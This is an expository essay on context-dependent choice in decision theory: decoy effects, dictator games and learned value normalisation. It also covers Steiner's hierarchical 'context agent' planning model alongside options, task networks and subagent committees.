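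But Salant and Rubinstein warn against using the model this way. In their example, a matchmaker chooses a man from a set to match with a particular woman. The best man depends on who the woman is, and a rational matchmaker should take that into account, so the woman isn't a frame, even if the notation allows her to be treated as one. By the same reasoning, whether a slice is the largest isn't a frame for someone who cares about manners. The theorist has to decide what is relevant before applying the model, and Broome's problem arises in making that decision.

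The model shows how much we can miss by ignoring the setting. Suppose someone chooses his favourite option in a good mood and his least favourite in a bad one. From x, y and z, ranked in that order, he sometimes chooses x and sometimes z, but never y. Offered only x and y, or only y and z, he sometimes chooses y. An observer who doesn't know about the moods can't find any ranking behind these choices. Similarly, suppose a consumer multiplies each item's utility by the number of advertisements for it, then chooses the item with the highest result. With enough advertising, she might buy anything. Someone who recorded her purchases without counting the advertisements would learn nothing about what she likes.

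### Properties that matter in one setting and not in another

Dietrich and List begin with how a person sees her options. An option in a setting has many properties, and only some of them motivate her. Their model combines a function M, which gives the set of properties that motivate her in each setting, with a fixed ranking of bundles of properties. She considers only the motivating properties of each option and chooses the option whose bundle of these properties ranks highest.

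The properties can depend on the option alone, like being low in fat, on the setting alone, like chocolate being on offer, or on both, like being the largest slice. For Sen's guest, M contains the same four properties in every setting: small, medium, large, and "not the largest", which we can call polite. As before, she ranks any polite slice ahead of any impolite one, and bigger slices first within each group.

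| Plate | How she sees the slices | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| small, medium | {small, polite}, {medium} | small |
| small, medium, large | {small, polite}, {medium, polite}, {large} | medium |

The guest herself doesn't change between the two plates. Dietrich and List contrast a guest like her with one they call Weak-willed William. At their dinner party, the host passes round a basket with two small apples and one big banana, and it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. William would like the banana, but he politely takes an apple. Then the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear. Its smell makes William forget his manners, and he takes the banana. In the model, politeness has dropped out of M, but his ranking of bundles is unchanged.

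William and the cake guest both change their choice because of something they don't take. A model that contains only menus and choices can't distinguish them, but the second model does so sensibly. The guest always cares about manners, and the setting determines which slices are polite, whereas William stops caring about manners when he smells chocolate. Dietrich and List associate her pattern with sophisticated rationality and his with bounded rationality, though they allow for exceptions to both. To say what William values, we would probably want to know whether he is later embarrassed by his choice.

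*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) gives a simpler reply to Sen. A norm first rules out some options, and the person then picks the one she likes best from those that remain. In the guest's case, the norm rules out the largest slice, and she takes the largest of the rest. This approach doesn't explain why she prefers more cake to less, whereas properties supply reasons for that part of the choice too.

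The model can still be empty, because it fits every possible choice function if the theorist may use any property at all, including "being this option in this setting". Dietrich and List therefore require a list of candidate properties in advance, and they prove exactly which choice functions a given list can explain. They also require that M be the same in any two settings with the same setting properties, so we can't say that William stopped caring about manners unless we can point to something, such as the pear, that made the difference. Dietrich and List argue that ordinary choice theory has the same problem, though less visibly, because somebody always has to decide what counts as an option.

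Their model also makes predictions about options a person has never met. We can't use a ranking of cakes to predict what the guest will do when her host serves cheese. But if we think size and politeness motivate her, we expect her to take the second-largest piece. This prediction fails if cheese changes what motivates her, and we can't rule that out from her past choices of cake.

Choices also don't always show which version of the model is right. We can often explain the same behaviour either by a change in what motivates a person or by a fixed motive that refers to the setting. Dietrich and List suggest using what people say, or measurements of the brain, to decide between these explanations. They suspect that people know more about which properties they care about than about what made them care, so William may be more reliable about his reasons than about how the chocolate affected them.

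### Decoys

A model this flexible needs experiments to constrain it. The most famous concern the *attraction effect*, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982. People choose between two products, one cheaper and one of higher quality. The experimenter then adds a decoy that is more expensive and lower in quality than the higher-quality product, but at least as good in quality as the cheaper one. Hardly anyone should buy the decoy, but adding it leads more people to choose the higher-quality product.

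In one of Simonson and Tversky's 1992 experiments, people chose between six dollars and an elegant pen, and about 36% took the pen. When a second, less attractive pen was also available, 46% took the elegant one. Fixed rankings that differ from person to person could explain the 36%, but the increase is harder to explain. If everyone has a fixed ranking, adding an option can only draw people away from the elegant pen, because anyone who ranks it first of the three also ranks it above the money.

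Dietrich and List's model can explain the decoy effect in two ways. People may always care about how many of the other options a product beats outright, or each decoy may make a new property matter, namely being better than that decoy. Both explanations fit the same choices, and both suggest that decoys should work whenever people can see that one option beats another.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the attraction effect may depend on experimenters describing products entirely in numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. The effect usually didn't appear when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a score for its quality. Also in 2014, Yang and Lynn found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts, and they too had trouble producing it with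 pictures and verbal descriptions.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect the effect in every case, because people have to notice that one option beats the decoy and not already have a strong preference between the other two. This is a fair point about any single failure, but it also implies that the effect is narrower than its fame suggests, since shoppers often have strong preferences and seldom see a score for durability. In *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) asked people to choose between films, which don't come with such scores, and reported that the decoys made no difference.

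The pen and toaster oven examples suggest that people facing an unfamiliar trade-off use whatever easy comparison is available, such as one between numbers in a column. They are poor evidence that people's values generally change with the options offered.

### Values learned beside other values

The setting in which someone first meets an option can also affect how she values it later. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two buttons that pay 10 and 5 points, and at other times between two that pay 4 and 1. She might store what each button pays. Or she might store how good it is for its pair, using *range normalisation*:

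normalised value = (v − min) / (max − min)

Here v is the button's payoff, and min and max are the lowest and highest payoffs in the pair. In the first pair, the 10 becomes (10 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 1 and the 5 becomes 0. In the second, the 4 becomes (4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1 and the 1 becomes 0. She still picks the higher payoff within each pair. But if she later has to choose between the 5 and the 4, she takes the 4 because its rescaled value is higher.

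Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) looked for such mistakes in *Two sides of the same coin*, which reports eight versions of an experiment with 800 participants in total. People learned by trial and error about pairs of symbols. A win was worth 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better symbol in each pair won 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, so the symbols were worth an average of 7.5 and 2.5 points in the 10-point pairs, and 0.75 and 0.25 in the 1-point pairs. When the experimenters then paired the worse symbol from a 10-point pair with the better symbol from a 1-point pair, people tended to choose the one worth 0.75 over the one worth 2.5.

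The researchers also made the first stage easier in some versions. People in those versions made more of these mistakes afterwards, as we would expect if they had become better at learning which symbol in each pair gave more reward, but not how much each one gave.

These choices don't necessarily violate contraction consistency. A person who always chooses the 4-point button over the 5-point one is ranking the buttons consistently. We call her choice a mistake only because we know she wants points. The polite guest's choices, by contrast, look inconsistent until we know what she wants.

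*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) proposes a different explanation. People may set themselves the goal of finding the best available option and find reaching it rewarding in itself, without rescaling the payoffs. They then learn a mixture of the payoff and this private reward. Suppose the two count equally, with payoffs divided by 10 and a private reward of 1 for picking the better option in a pair. The 10 is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the 5 is worth 0.25, the 4 is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and the 1 is worth 0.05. She still prefers the 4 to the 5, but she also prefers the 10 to the 4, whereas full range normalisation makes those two equal.

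The explanations' predictions differ more clearly with three options. If the payoffs are 10, 6 and 2, range normalisation puts the 6 halfway up the scale. On the goal account, the 6 earns no private reward because it isn't the best option, so its value should be closer to the bottom than to the top. Across seven data sets, some of them new, Molinaro and Collins found that their goal-based model explained people's choices as well as range normalisation or better. Bavard and Palminteri, in a study of the same year with sets of two and three options, supported range normalisation over a rival rule that divides each payoff by the total on offer. But they also had to adjust the simple formula, because people valued middle options less than it predicts.

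Which explanation is right affects what we can conclude about people's values. Under the first, the learner wants points but remembers them inaccurately. Under the second, she also wants to get the better result each time she chooses. That desire may be real, or she may have picked it up only for the experiment. We can't tell from her button choices whether she would miss getting the better result.

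### When taking is an option

In a *dictator game*, an experimenter gives one player some money and lets her pass any of it to a stranger, who has no say. Purely selfish players would pass nothing, but many people give something, and economists used to treat this as a measure of how much people care about strangers. John List questioned this reading in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). In his baseline, both players had $5, and the dictator had another $5 from which she could give. About 71% gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the stranger, only about 35% gave anything, and when they could take up to $5, about 10% did.

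If each person had a fixed ranking of the possible splits, the extra option would change the behaviour only of those who chose it. Half the givers in the baseline would then have to like taking a dollar best, but still prefer giving money away to leaving things as they are, which is hard to imagine. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found the same kind of reversal in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, in which people who would apparently have given money took it when they had the chance.

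One explanation is that dictators, like the person who avoids taking the largest slice, care about how their behaviour compares with what they could have done. In the baseline, giving nothing is the most selfish option. When the dictator can also take the stranger's money, giving nothing becomes a moderate choice, and she can make it with a clear conscience. If so, the experiment measures manners as much as generosity. Krupka and Weber (2013) found support for this explanation by having a separate group rate how socially appropriate each action was. People judged the same final split more harshly if the dictator reached it by taking money than by failing to give, and the ratings helped to predict what dictators did.

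Bardsley leaned towards another explanation. Handing the dictator money and asking how much she would like to give away strongly suggests that she is expected to give some. Adding an option to take money changes what the choice suggests. On this account, the dictator is more like the diner who saw frog's legs on the menu, because she uses the options to work out what kind of situation she is in and what the experimenter expects of her. Her giving might then tell us very little about how she treats strangers outside the laboratory.

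The two explanations are hard to separate because norms vary with the situation, and people use clues to work out which norm applies. Either way, the amount someone gives in the baseline isn't a fixed measure of how much she values a stranger's welfare. A model that used it as one would badly overestimate her generosity in the game with taking, and might underestimate it in other settings.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

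Most of these experiments use a handful of choices designed to produce a particular effect. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) instead collected people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose each gamble.

Some of the networks had to value each gamble separately and predict the choice from the two values, V(A) and V(B). Expected utility theory has this form, as do many alternatives to it, including ones in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are. A less restricted network could process both gambles together, so that how much a prize or a probability counted in A could depend on what was in B. With this much data, the less restricted network predicted choices clearly better than the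 best network that valued each gamble separately.

The researchers then looked for a simpler model that did nearly as well. Theirs has two ways of turning money into utility and two ways of weighting probabilities, and the pair of gambles determines how much each counts. This resembles a setting that selects which considerations matter. But we can't tell from the data whether any one person switches between them, because the networks predicted what share of people chose each gamble, and different people may have been using different methods. Pairs alone also can't test contraction consistency, because removing an option from a pair leaves only one.

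The online participants may not always have chosen carefully. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, examined pairs in which one gamble was better than the other regardless of a person's taste for risk. On these pairs, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than those of people in a laboratory study. A network trained on the laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added structured random errors. The original networks had therefore probably learned, in part, when people click carelessly.

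## Agents that plan by moving between small models

The models so far treat a choice as a single event, in which a person picks one of several options. But one choice can lead to a smaller problem with options of its own. Someone who decides to go to the shop, for example, still has to find her shoes. Steiner designed context agents to describe this kind of planning.

### The definition

In *Hierarchical planning*, a context agent has six parts, {C, c₀, R₀, Act, Obs, T}:

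- C is the set of contexts.
- c₀ is the starting context.
- R₀ is the reward function for the starting context.
- Act is the set of real-world actions, such as contracting a particular muscle.
- Obs is the set of possible observations.
- T takes a context and an action chosen in it, and returns a new context together with a reward function for it.

Each context has four parts, {S, A_s, P, I}. S, A_s and P are the states, actions and probabilities of an MDP. The function I maps everything the agent has done and observed so far to its current state.

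The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. It begins in c₀ with R₀.
2. It uses I to work out its current state.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward from that state, and selects the policy's first action, a.
4. If a isn't in Act, the agent switches to the context and reward function that T returns for a, and goes back to step 2.
5. If a is in Act, the agent performs it, records what it observes and goes back to step 1.

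An action outside Act therefore has two roles. When the shopper is planning her day, "cycle to the shop" stands for a move from being at home to being at the shop. Once she has chosen it, it becomes the goal of a more detailed plan, with actions like putting on her shoes.

After each muscle movement, she starts again from the plan for the whole day. Steiner calls this the simple case. She can still get through an errand, because I takes her history into account, including whether she is already halfway there. But anything she needs to keep track of must appear in the states. If she isn't sure whether the shop is open, for example, her context needs different states for different degrees of confidence.

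### A broken bicycle light

Suppose that getting food is worth 10 to the shopper. Her starting context is a simple model of the day, with two ways to get food. Cycling to the shop succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and takes time and effort worth 2, while a delivery succeeds with a probability of 0.95 and costs 5.

| | Chance of success | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 0.9 | 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
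| Delivery | 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |
| Cycling without a light | 0.9 | 6 | 9 − 6 = 3 |

She chooses to cycle, which opens a shop context. The first step in that context is to ride to the shop, which opens a cycling context. Her light fails just as she sets off, which raises the true cost of cycling to 6. A planner with one complete model of the world would compare 3 with 4.5 and order a delivery.

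The shopper returns to the day context after every action, so she can change her mind often. But if the day context has no state for a broken light, she compares 7 with 4.5 each time and chooses the shop. Her cycling context has a state for the broken light but doesn't include ordering a delivery as an action, so none of her contexts contains both the problem and the solution.

The mistake leaves her 1.5 worse off. If the light fails on one trip in fifty, she loses an average of 0.03 per trip. To avoid the mistake, she would need to add the light to the day context, and by the same reasoning she should add flat tyres, ice and lost keys. There would soon be too many combinations to manage, as with the items on the supermarket's shelves. She may well be better off leaving them all out and sometimes making a bad decision.

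People might not make this mistake. Someone who saw that her light was dead might stop and reconsider the whole trip. We could model this by adding a "think again" action to the cycling context. But if that action only reopened the day context, she would choose to cycle again, so it would have to open a context that included both the light and the delivery.

### Batteries and endless loops

In Steiner's version of the story, the light goes out on the way to the shop and he decides to buy batteries there. "Buy batteries" is an action in the cycling context, and choosing it reopens the shop context with a different reward function. Suppose the tofu is in the left aisle and the batteries are in the right. The best policy is to turn left at the door when the reward is 10 for leaving with tofu, and right when it is 3 for leaving with batteries.

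Most hierarchical planners, Steiner notes, move only from the general to the specific. A context agent can go from planning a shopping trip to riding a bicycle and back to planning a shopping trip. The trouble is that it may never stop:

1. In the shop context, the shopper isn't there yet, so she chooses "ride to the shop". This opens the cycling context with a reward for arriving.
2. In the cycling context, her light is out, so she chooses "buy batteries". This reopens the shop context with a reward for batteries.
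3. She still isn't at the shop, so she chooses "ride to the shop" again.
4. T depends only on the context and the action, so she gets the same cycling context with the same reward for arriving. She hasn't done anything in the meantime, so she has observed nothing new and infers the same state. She chooses "buy batteries" again.

If she always makes the same choice in the same position, she will go round this loop forever without moving a muscle.

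Steiner therefore requires that the agent eventually take a real-world action with probability 1. One way to ensure this is to include a context that contains only real-world actions and always give the agent some chance of reaching it. If the shopper has a chance q of leaving the loop on each pass, she is still in it after n passes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1, she needs ten passes on average and has a 0.5% chance of needing more than fifty. Steiner argues that permanent traps are extremely rare when the transitions are random, and suggests adding some noise when the planning is deterministic.

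Noise will make her do something, but not necessarily something sensible. She might ride off without a light or take her shoes off again.

### Options within a single model

Researchers had been working on plans at several scales for decades before Steiner's post. One well-known approach is the *options* framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). It starts with one MDP for the whole task. An option is a course of action within this MDP that can last one step, such as a muscle twitch, or many, such as opening a door. It consists of a set of states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The agent can start the option "open the door" wherever there is a door, then reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and stops when the door is open.

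Options can make planning much faster. In one example, an agent has to reach a doorway in a grid of four rooms. If it plans in single moves, each round of calculation extends its knowledge of the best route by one square. If it has options for walking to each doorway, it has a complete and optimal policy after two rounds.

The agent doesn't have to finish an option it has started. At each step, it can compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing afresh, and switch if choosing afresh is better. Sutton and colleagues prove that this is never worse than finishing every option, and that it is strictly better if there is any chance that the agent will switch. In their example, an agent crosses a landscape by heading for one landmark after another. It takes 600 steps if it goes all the way to each landmark, and 474 if it can cut corners by switching early. The best possible route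 takes 425.

A shopper who planned like this would order the delivery. All her options share one set of states, which includes the condition of the light, so she would see that continuing to cycle is worth 3 and choosing afresh is worth 4.5. The context agent reconsiders just as often, but with a model that leaves out the light. Sutton and colleagues note that if an agent's models of its options are correct, its plan will be worth as much as it expects, whereas planners that simplify the states generally have no such guarantee, even when their models are correct.

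Sutton and colleagues also describe how to use a subgoal to find a policy for an option. For example, they give the intended doorway a value of 1 and the other doorway a value of 0, then look for the best policy. The reward functions that T returns serve a similar purpose. In both cases the theorist must supply the subgoals, though psychologists have since studied which ones people choose.

### Task networks and planning one step at a time

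In their basic version, planners that use *hierarchical task networks* have no reward function. As *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains, such a planner starts with a task to carry out instead of a state to reach. It breaks compound tasks into smaller ones until it has only primitive tasks, which it can carry out directly. Each compound task has one or more methods for breaking it down. One method for "get food" might be to ride to the shop, buy food and ride home, and another might be to order a delivery and answer the door. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) compares these methods to the rules of a grammar, which turn an abstract unit like "sentence" into a string of words.

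A plan counts as a solution only if the methods can produce it. Breaking into a neighbour's kitchen would also provide food, but the planner can't generate that plan unless "get food" has a method for burglary. *Introduction to AI Planning* describes this approach as controversial because whoever writes the methods supplies a good part of the solution.

A task-network planner finishes its plan before anyone acts on it. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* describes a robot that commits to a rough plan, works out only the first step in detail, carries it out, and then works out the next. A commenter under Steiner's post intended to model people in much the same way.

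In one example, the robot has to wash an object and put it in a storage room. Its first plan has two steps, washing the object and storing it. The robot doesn't consider that the object must be in the washer until it plans the washing in detail, and later it discovers that it has to clear other objects out of the way. In a larger task, cleaning and tidying a house, it made 169 plans to carry out 65 steps, and the longest plan had only 7 steps. The search for a plan grows exponentially with the plan's length, so this takes far less computation than looking for one plan with 65 steps.

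When this robot plans a step, its subgoal includes whatever the rest of the plan requires. For instance, after the wash it must get the object into storage while keeping it clean. A context agent has only the reward function that T returns. If that function rewards only a quick arrival at the shop, the shopper may arrive without her wallet.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's planner also can't get stuck in a loop, as a context agent can. Each time it plans a step, it takes more of that step's requirements into account, until it has accounted for all of them. They prove that the robot will then reach its goal if the goal is possible. The proof assumes that the robot can undo its actions, so it doesn't cover a robot that breaks an egg to get it out of the way.

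### Returning to an unfinished plan

When tasks or models can call each other in a circle, some questions about them have no general solution. For task networks, *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* cites a 1996 result by Erol, Hendler and Nau that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a plan exists. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) explains that an algorithm can do so if no task leads back to itself, or if the methods put all their tasks in a fixed order.

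Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) found a similar limit in *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, which is about MDPs that can call one another or themselves. When one MDP calls another, the agent adds the unfinished one to a stack and returns to it when the second has finished. No algorithm can tell in every case whether some strategy earns more than a given amount, even assuming that every strategy finishes in a finite number of steps on average.

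A context agent has no stack, which makes its loops easy to detect. Suppose it has five contexts with ten actions each. T then has 50 possible inputs, so the agent can encounter at most 51 combinations of context and reward function, including the one it starts with. If its planning is deterministic and it has switched 51 times without acting, it has repeated a combination and will never act.

But without a stack, the shopper can't return to an unfinished plan. Suppose she escapes her loop and reaches the shop. Her next plan starts from the day context, which has no state for the light. She then reopens the shop context with the reward for food and leaves without batteries. She notices that the light is out and decides to buy some only when she is back on her bicycle. Many people have done this, but it probably shouldn't count as a success for the model, since Steiner didn't set out to explain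 forgetting. The lapse also disappears if we add "needs batteries" to the states of the day context.

### Ways of writing a goal down

The shopper's goals have so far been reward functions, but goals can be written in other ways. In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists do for sentences. On their account, a reward function refers to a preference between policies, and its numbers, like utilities, have no meaning by themselves.

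A given notation may not be able to express every preference. Abel and Ho report a theorem that some ways of dividing policies into good and bad don't correspond to any reward function that depends only on the current step. For example, suppose the shopper is happy to cycle or take the bus, as long as she travels the same way in both directions. Let b be the reward for cycling to the shop and u the reward for taking the bus there. Cycling both ways has to beat taking the bus there and cycling back, so b must be greater than u. Taking the bus both ways has to beat cycling there and taking the bus back, so u must be greater than b. No reward function can satisfy both, unless her state at the shop includes how she got there.

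Other notations in Abel and Ho's survey include logical conditions that the world must meet, formulas about the order of events (such as fixing the light before riding in the dark), and programs that calculate rewards.

Two goals, such as "eat out less" and "cook at home more", can also favour similar behaviour but differ in how easy they are to plan for. Abel and Ho point out that it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. This could matter a great deal to a context agent, because "eat out less" might open a context full of restaurants and "cook at home more" a context full of recipes.

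Planning for two goals together can produce different behaviour from planning for each separately and combining the plans. If the shopper follows her best plan for tofu and then her best plan for batteries, she might queue at the till twice. She would queue only once if she planned with a reward function that covered both. But T returns only one reward function at a time, so she will plan the combined trip only if one of her actions represents it.

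Subgoals can undermine the goal they are meant to serve. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and motivates herself with the subgoal of beating her time from the day before. If she is rewarded for every improvement, her best policy is to keep slowing down so that she can improve again. In 1999 Ng and colleagues worked out what form such extra rewards must take to leave the best policy unchanged. In the simplest case, each state s gets a number Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The runner then loses exactly as much reward by slowing down as she gains by recovering. Steiner's definition doesn't require the rewards that T returns to have this form, or to be connected with R₀ in any other way.

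### What the starting reward function leaves out

We therefore can't tell what a context agent is trying to achieve from R₀ alone. Suppose two shoppers have the same day context and the same R₀, which gives 10 for having food at home, minus the effort of getting it. When they decide to get groceries, the first shopper's T opens a context for going to the shop, while the second's opens a context for robbing the neighbours. If both contexts lead to food nine times out of ten and take 2 units of effort, both shoppers expect 7 and do as well as they can by R₀. The moral difference between them lies entirely in T and the contexts it opens.

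In the options framework, all options share one reward function, so penalising theft in that function reduces the value of every option that involves stealing. In a context agent, the rewards in a more detailed context do not affect the calculation in the context that opened it. Even if robbing the neighbours carried a large penalty in the second shopper's burglary context, she would still choose "get groceries" in the day context.

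Steiner acknowledges this and says that optimisation can be "hidden" from the starting context, both in what T has learned and in the details that more concrete contexts fill in. He thinks people's goals work similarly. We can tell someone to get groceries without telling them to pay, because we expect them to fill that in. He describes the agent's goals as preferences over whole histories of the world, in which an extended episode such as a shopping trip can count as a single state. But an agent can fill in unstated details well only if it has learned a great deal from people, so Steiner gave up some of his hopes that a machine could learn useful contexts by itself.

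This is more of a problem for interpreting the shopper than for predicting her. Suppose she always buys free-range eggs and always cycles when her light is broken. Both habits come from her contexts and from T, but buying the eggs probably reflects something she values, while the cycling probably reflects a gap in her model of the day. The definition treats both habits alike, so we would need further evidence to tell them apart, such as whether she changes her mind when someone reminds her about deliveries.

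### A menu that opens another context

Like Sen's dinner guest, a context agent can violate contraction consistency, even if R₀, T and all its contexts stay the same. Suppose a shop sells plain tofu for £2 and smoked tofu for £3. A shopper doing her weekly shop wants the cheapest tofu, so she takes the plain. The next week, the shop also has a £9 gift hamper of tofu. The hamper reminds her that friends are coming to dinner, and she starts planning in a dinner-party context, where the reward is how much her guests will enjoy the food minus the price.

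| | Price | Guests' enjoyment | Reward for the dinner party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoked | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Hamper | 9 | 10 | 1 |

She now takes the smoked tofu. If the shop removed the hamper, she would go back to the plain tofu, although she never wanted the hamper. She has learned nothing new about either kind. Seeing the hamper changed her state in the starting context, which changed the action she chose there, and that action opened a different context.

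In Dietrich and List's model, we could say that the hamper made taste one of the properties that motivate her. The context agent model also explains how this happened, and predicts that her other choices should change while she is planning a dinner party. For example, she might buy a different wine even if the wines on offer are the same as last week. A decoy that works only by making one product look good beside another shouldn't change her other choices.

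Without such evidence, however, we can explain any set of choices by inventing a new context for each menu. The model then rules out no set of choices, and the same is true of a ranking of outcomes when each outcome includes the whole menu.

### Many models at once

One commenter under Steiner's post doubted that people plan in one context at a time and proposed a "giant soup of models" instead, with many active at once and each able to activate others. While someone is shopping, the model "I am in the store" stays active. A faster one, for finding the noodles, comes and goes, and a slower one covers the whole outing, including the bus home. Some groups of models are mostly connected to each other, like everything a person knows about chess strategy. We could call such a group a context, but it would only be a pattern in the connections, not a basic part of the mind.

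Steiner agreed that this would be more powerful and more like human thought. He kept the separate contexts mainly because they make it easier to talk about an agent with a fixed goal that people can understand, and he had said in the post that he wasn't attached to the exact formulation. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to describe how people picture their own goals, but it doesn't help much with predicting what they do. If the shopper's models of her day and of her bicycle were active together, the broken light could make her think of ordering a delivery. Experiments would be needed to find out how often people carry on cycling in such cases, and if they rarely do, separate contexts would be the wrong model.

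The same commenter worried that the approach amounts to telling an agent not to think creatively, since creativity means making connections that don't come to mind immediately. If her bicycle light is broken, for example, the shopper might tape her phone to the handlebars. Steiner thought the worry was partly right. A context agent can deliberately choose an action such as "design a new solution", and it can find surprising plans when it searches a complicated context. It might also open a context that combines two others, such as one for bicycles and one for phones, though he wasn't sure an agent could learn to do this by imitating people. He accepted that something is lost because each reward function applies only within its own context and isn't meant to extend to new states, but he considered this restriction a key feature of the model.

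Steiner's replies mostly concern new uses for contexts the agent already has. The definition fixes the set of contexts C, but someone who learns chess seems to acquire a new one. Steiner calls acquiring contexts a thorny problem, because a new context has to describe part of the world well and consist of actions the agent already knows how to carry out.

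## A person as several agents, and action triggered by cues

A context agent works towards one goal at a time, but people often want several things at once. As one remedy for truly inconsistent desires, Buchak considered treating a person as being of two minds. Some theorists go further and model a person as a group of *subagents*, parts that each have their own goals.

### A committee with vetoes

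In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagines a committee that can exchange one thing for another only if no member objects. Each member has an ordinary utility function and objects to any exchange that would lower its utility. Suppose the shopper is considering three jobs, and one part of her cares about money and another about free time.

| | Money | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A: a job in the city | 3 | 1 |
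| A−: the same job with lower pay and longer hours | 2 | 0 |
| B: a part-time job | 1 | 3 |

If she has A−, both members approve a move to A. Every other move between these jobs makes at least one member worse off, so the committee blocks it. If she starts with A or B, she keeps it.

Nobody can lead her from A to A− by a series of exchanges, because the committee permits only exchanges that leave every member at least as well off, and A− is worse than A for both members. Yet no single utility function describes her preferences, if we count having no preference as indifference. A and B would need the same utility, and so would B and A−, which would make A and A− equal, but she prefers A. She is in the same position as the woman with the Fabergé egg, the wedding album and the egg minus a dollar.

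We could still assign numbers that put A above A− and B anywhere, but this would invent a preference between B and the other jobs. Wentworth argues that some systems do prefer to keep what they have, and the committee models this preference.

He adds that a committee can represent any preferences among a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The *order dimension* of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed. Here it is two, because a single member would have to rank A against B.

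### Preferences that depend on the route

Wentworth thinks people resemble such committees because what they want seems to depend heavily on their past. His example is someone who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. To describe him consistently, we split "in New York" into two states, one for each city he might have come from. He can't move directly between these states, so he has no preference between them. This gap in his preferences lets us describe them with a committee.

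Financial markets work in a similar way. Prices may return to last year's levels, but if trading in between made cautious investors richer and bold ones poorer, the market as a whole will hold different assets.

A commenter worried that the argument proves too much, as the theorems about utility functions seem to. People who talk about subagents usually mean that the mind has separate parts, not just that a person's preferences have gaps. The first of Wentworth's two answers was that ruling out cycles is a serious restriction, because most possible patterns of preference contain them. This is true when the states are fixed in advance, but less convincing once we can split them by route, because then even Omohundro's taxi passenger never returns to the same state.

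His second answer was a conjecture that evolution can improve a mind more easily if it is made of subagents. Changing one subagent usually produces another mind that doesn't waste resources by going in circles, while most changes to a mind with a different design would introduce such waste. This is a reason to look for subagents in the brain, but it doesn't show that they are there.

We can't infer from the shopper's choices how many members she has. Suppose we add a third whose utilities are the averages of the other two: 2 for A, 1 for A− and 2 for B. Whenever the first two both accept an exchange, the third does too, so adding it doesn't change her choices. That makes it risky to treat the members as parts of her mind without evidence from outside her choices.

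Wentworth left open what happens under uncertainty. A result by Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, suggests an answer. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, a set of expected utilities represents a person's preferences, instead of just one. The set is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members, such as the third one above. But Nau starts from axioms, while Wentworth wanted to start from the requirement that nobody can exploit the agent.

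### Choosing when nothing is settled

The veto rule specifies when the shopper should give up a job she has, but not which job an unemployed person should take. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) proposes a rule for picking from a menu when preferences are incomplete. Roughly, a person chooses an option if she prefers nothing on the menu to it and prefers it to at least one other option.

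When she is offered only A and B, she can't compare them, so neither passes the second part of the test and she puts off the decision. If we add A− to the menu, A passes because it beats A−. B still beats nothing, so she takes A. This is the attraction effect, with A− as the decoy. The model also accounts for people's tendency to stick with what they have.

This rule neatly explains why a decoy might work, but the decoy effect often fails to appear outside experiments that describe the options with numbers. If people usually ignore decoys when choosing between ordinary goods, either they don't use this rule or they have few gaps in their preferences for such goods. Gaps seem more likely when the choice is between, for example, political freedom and material security. One reader of Wentworth's post suggested that vetoes describe people well when they have to trade off things they hold sacred.

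### Whether the members would give up their vetoes

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee would do better to sign a contract that turns them into a single agent with a utility function.

Suppose half the time the shopper has A− and gets an offer of B, and the other half she has B and gets an offer of A. If either member can veto a trade, she refuses both offers. The money member expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the free-time member expects 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the members instead agree beforehand that the money member will allow moves from A− to B and the free-time member will allow moves from B to A, she ends up with B half the time and A half the time, and each member expects 2.

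The simple contract doesn't always suit both members. If the shopper starts with B three times out of four, the free-time member expects 2.25 with vetoes and only 1.5 with the contract. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. The free-time member allows the move from B to A with a probability of one third. The shopper then ends up with B as often as she did with vetoes, and with A instead of A− the remaining quarter of the time. Both members gain 0.25 compared with vetoes.

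According to the general argument, whenever a committee prefers option B to option A but can't compare either with option C, some random contract would make every member better off. If no such trio of options is left, the committee's preferences fit a utility function. So a committee that takes every chance to improve its position should end up as a single agent.

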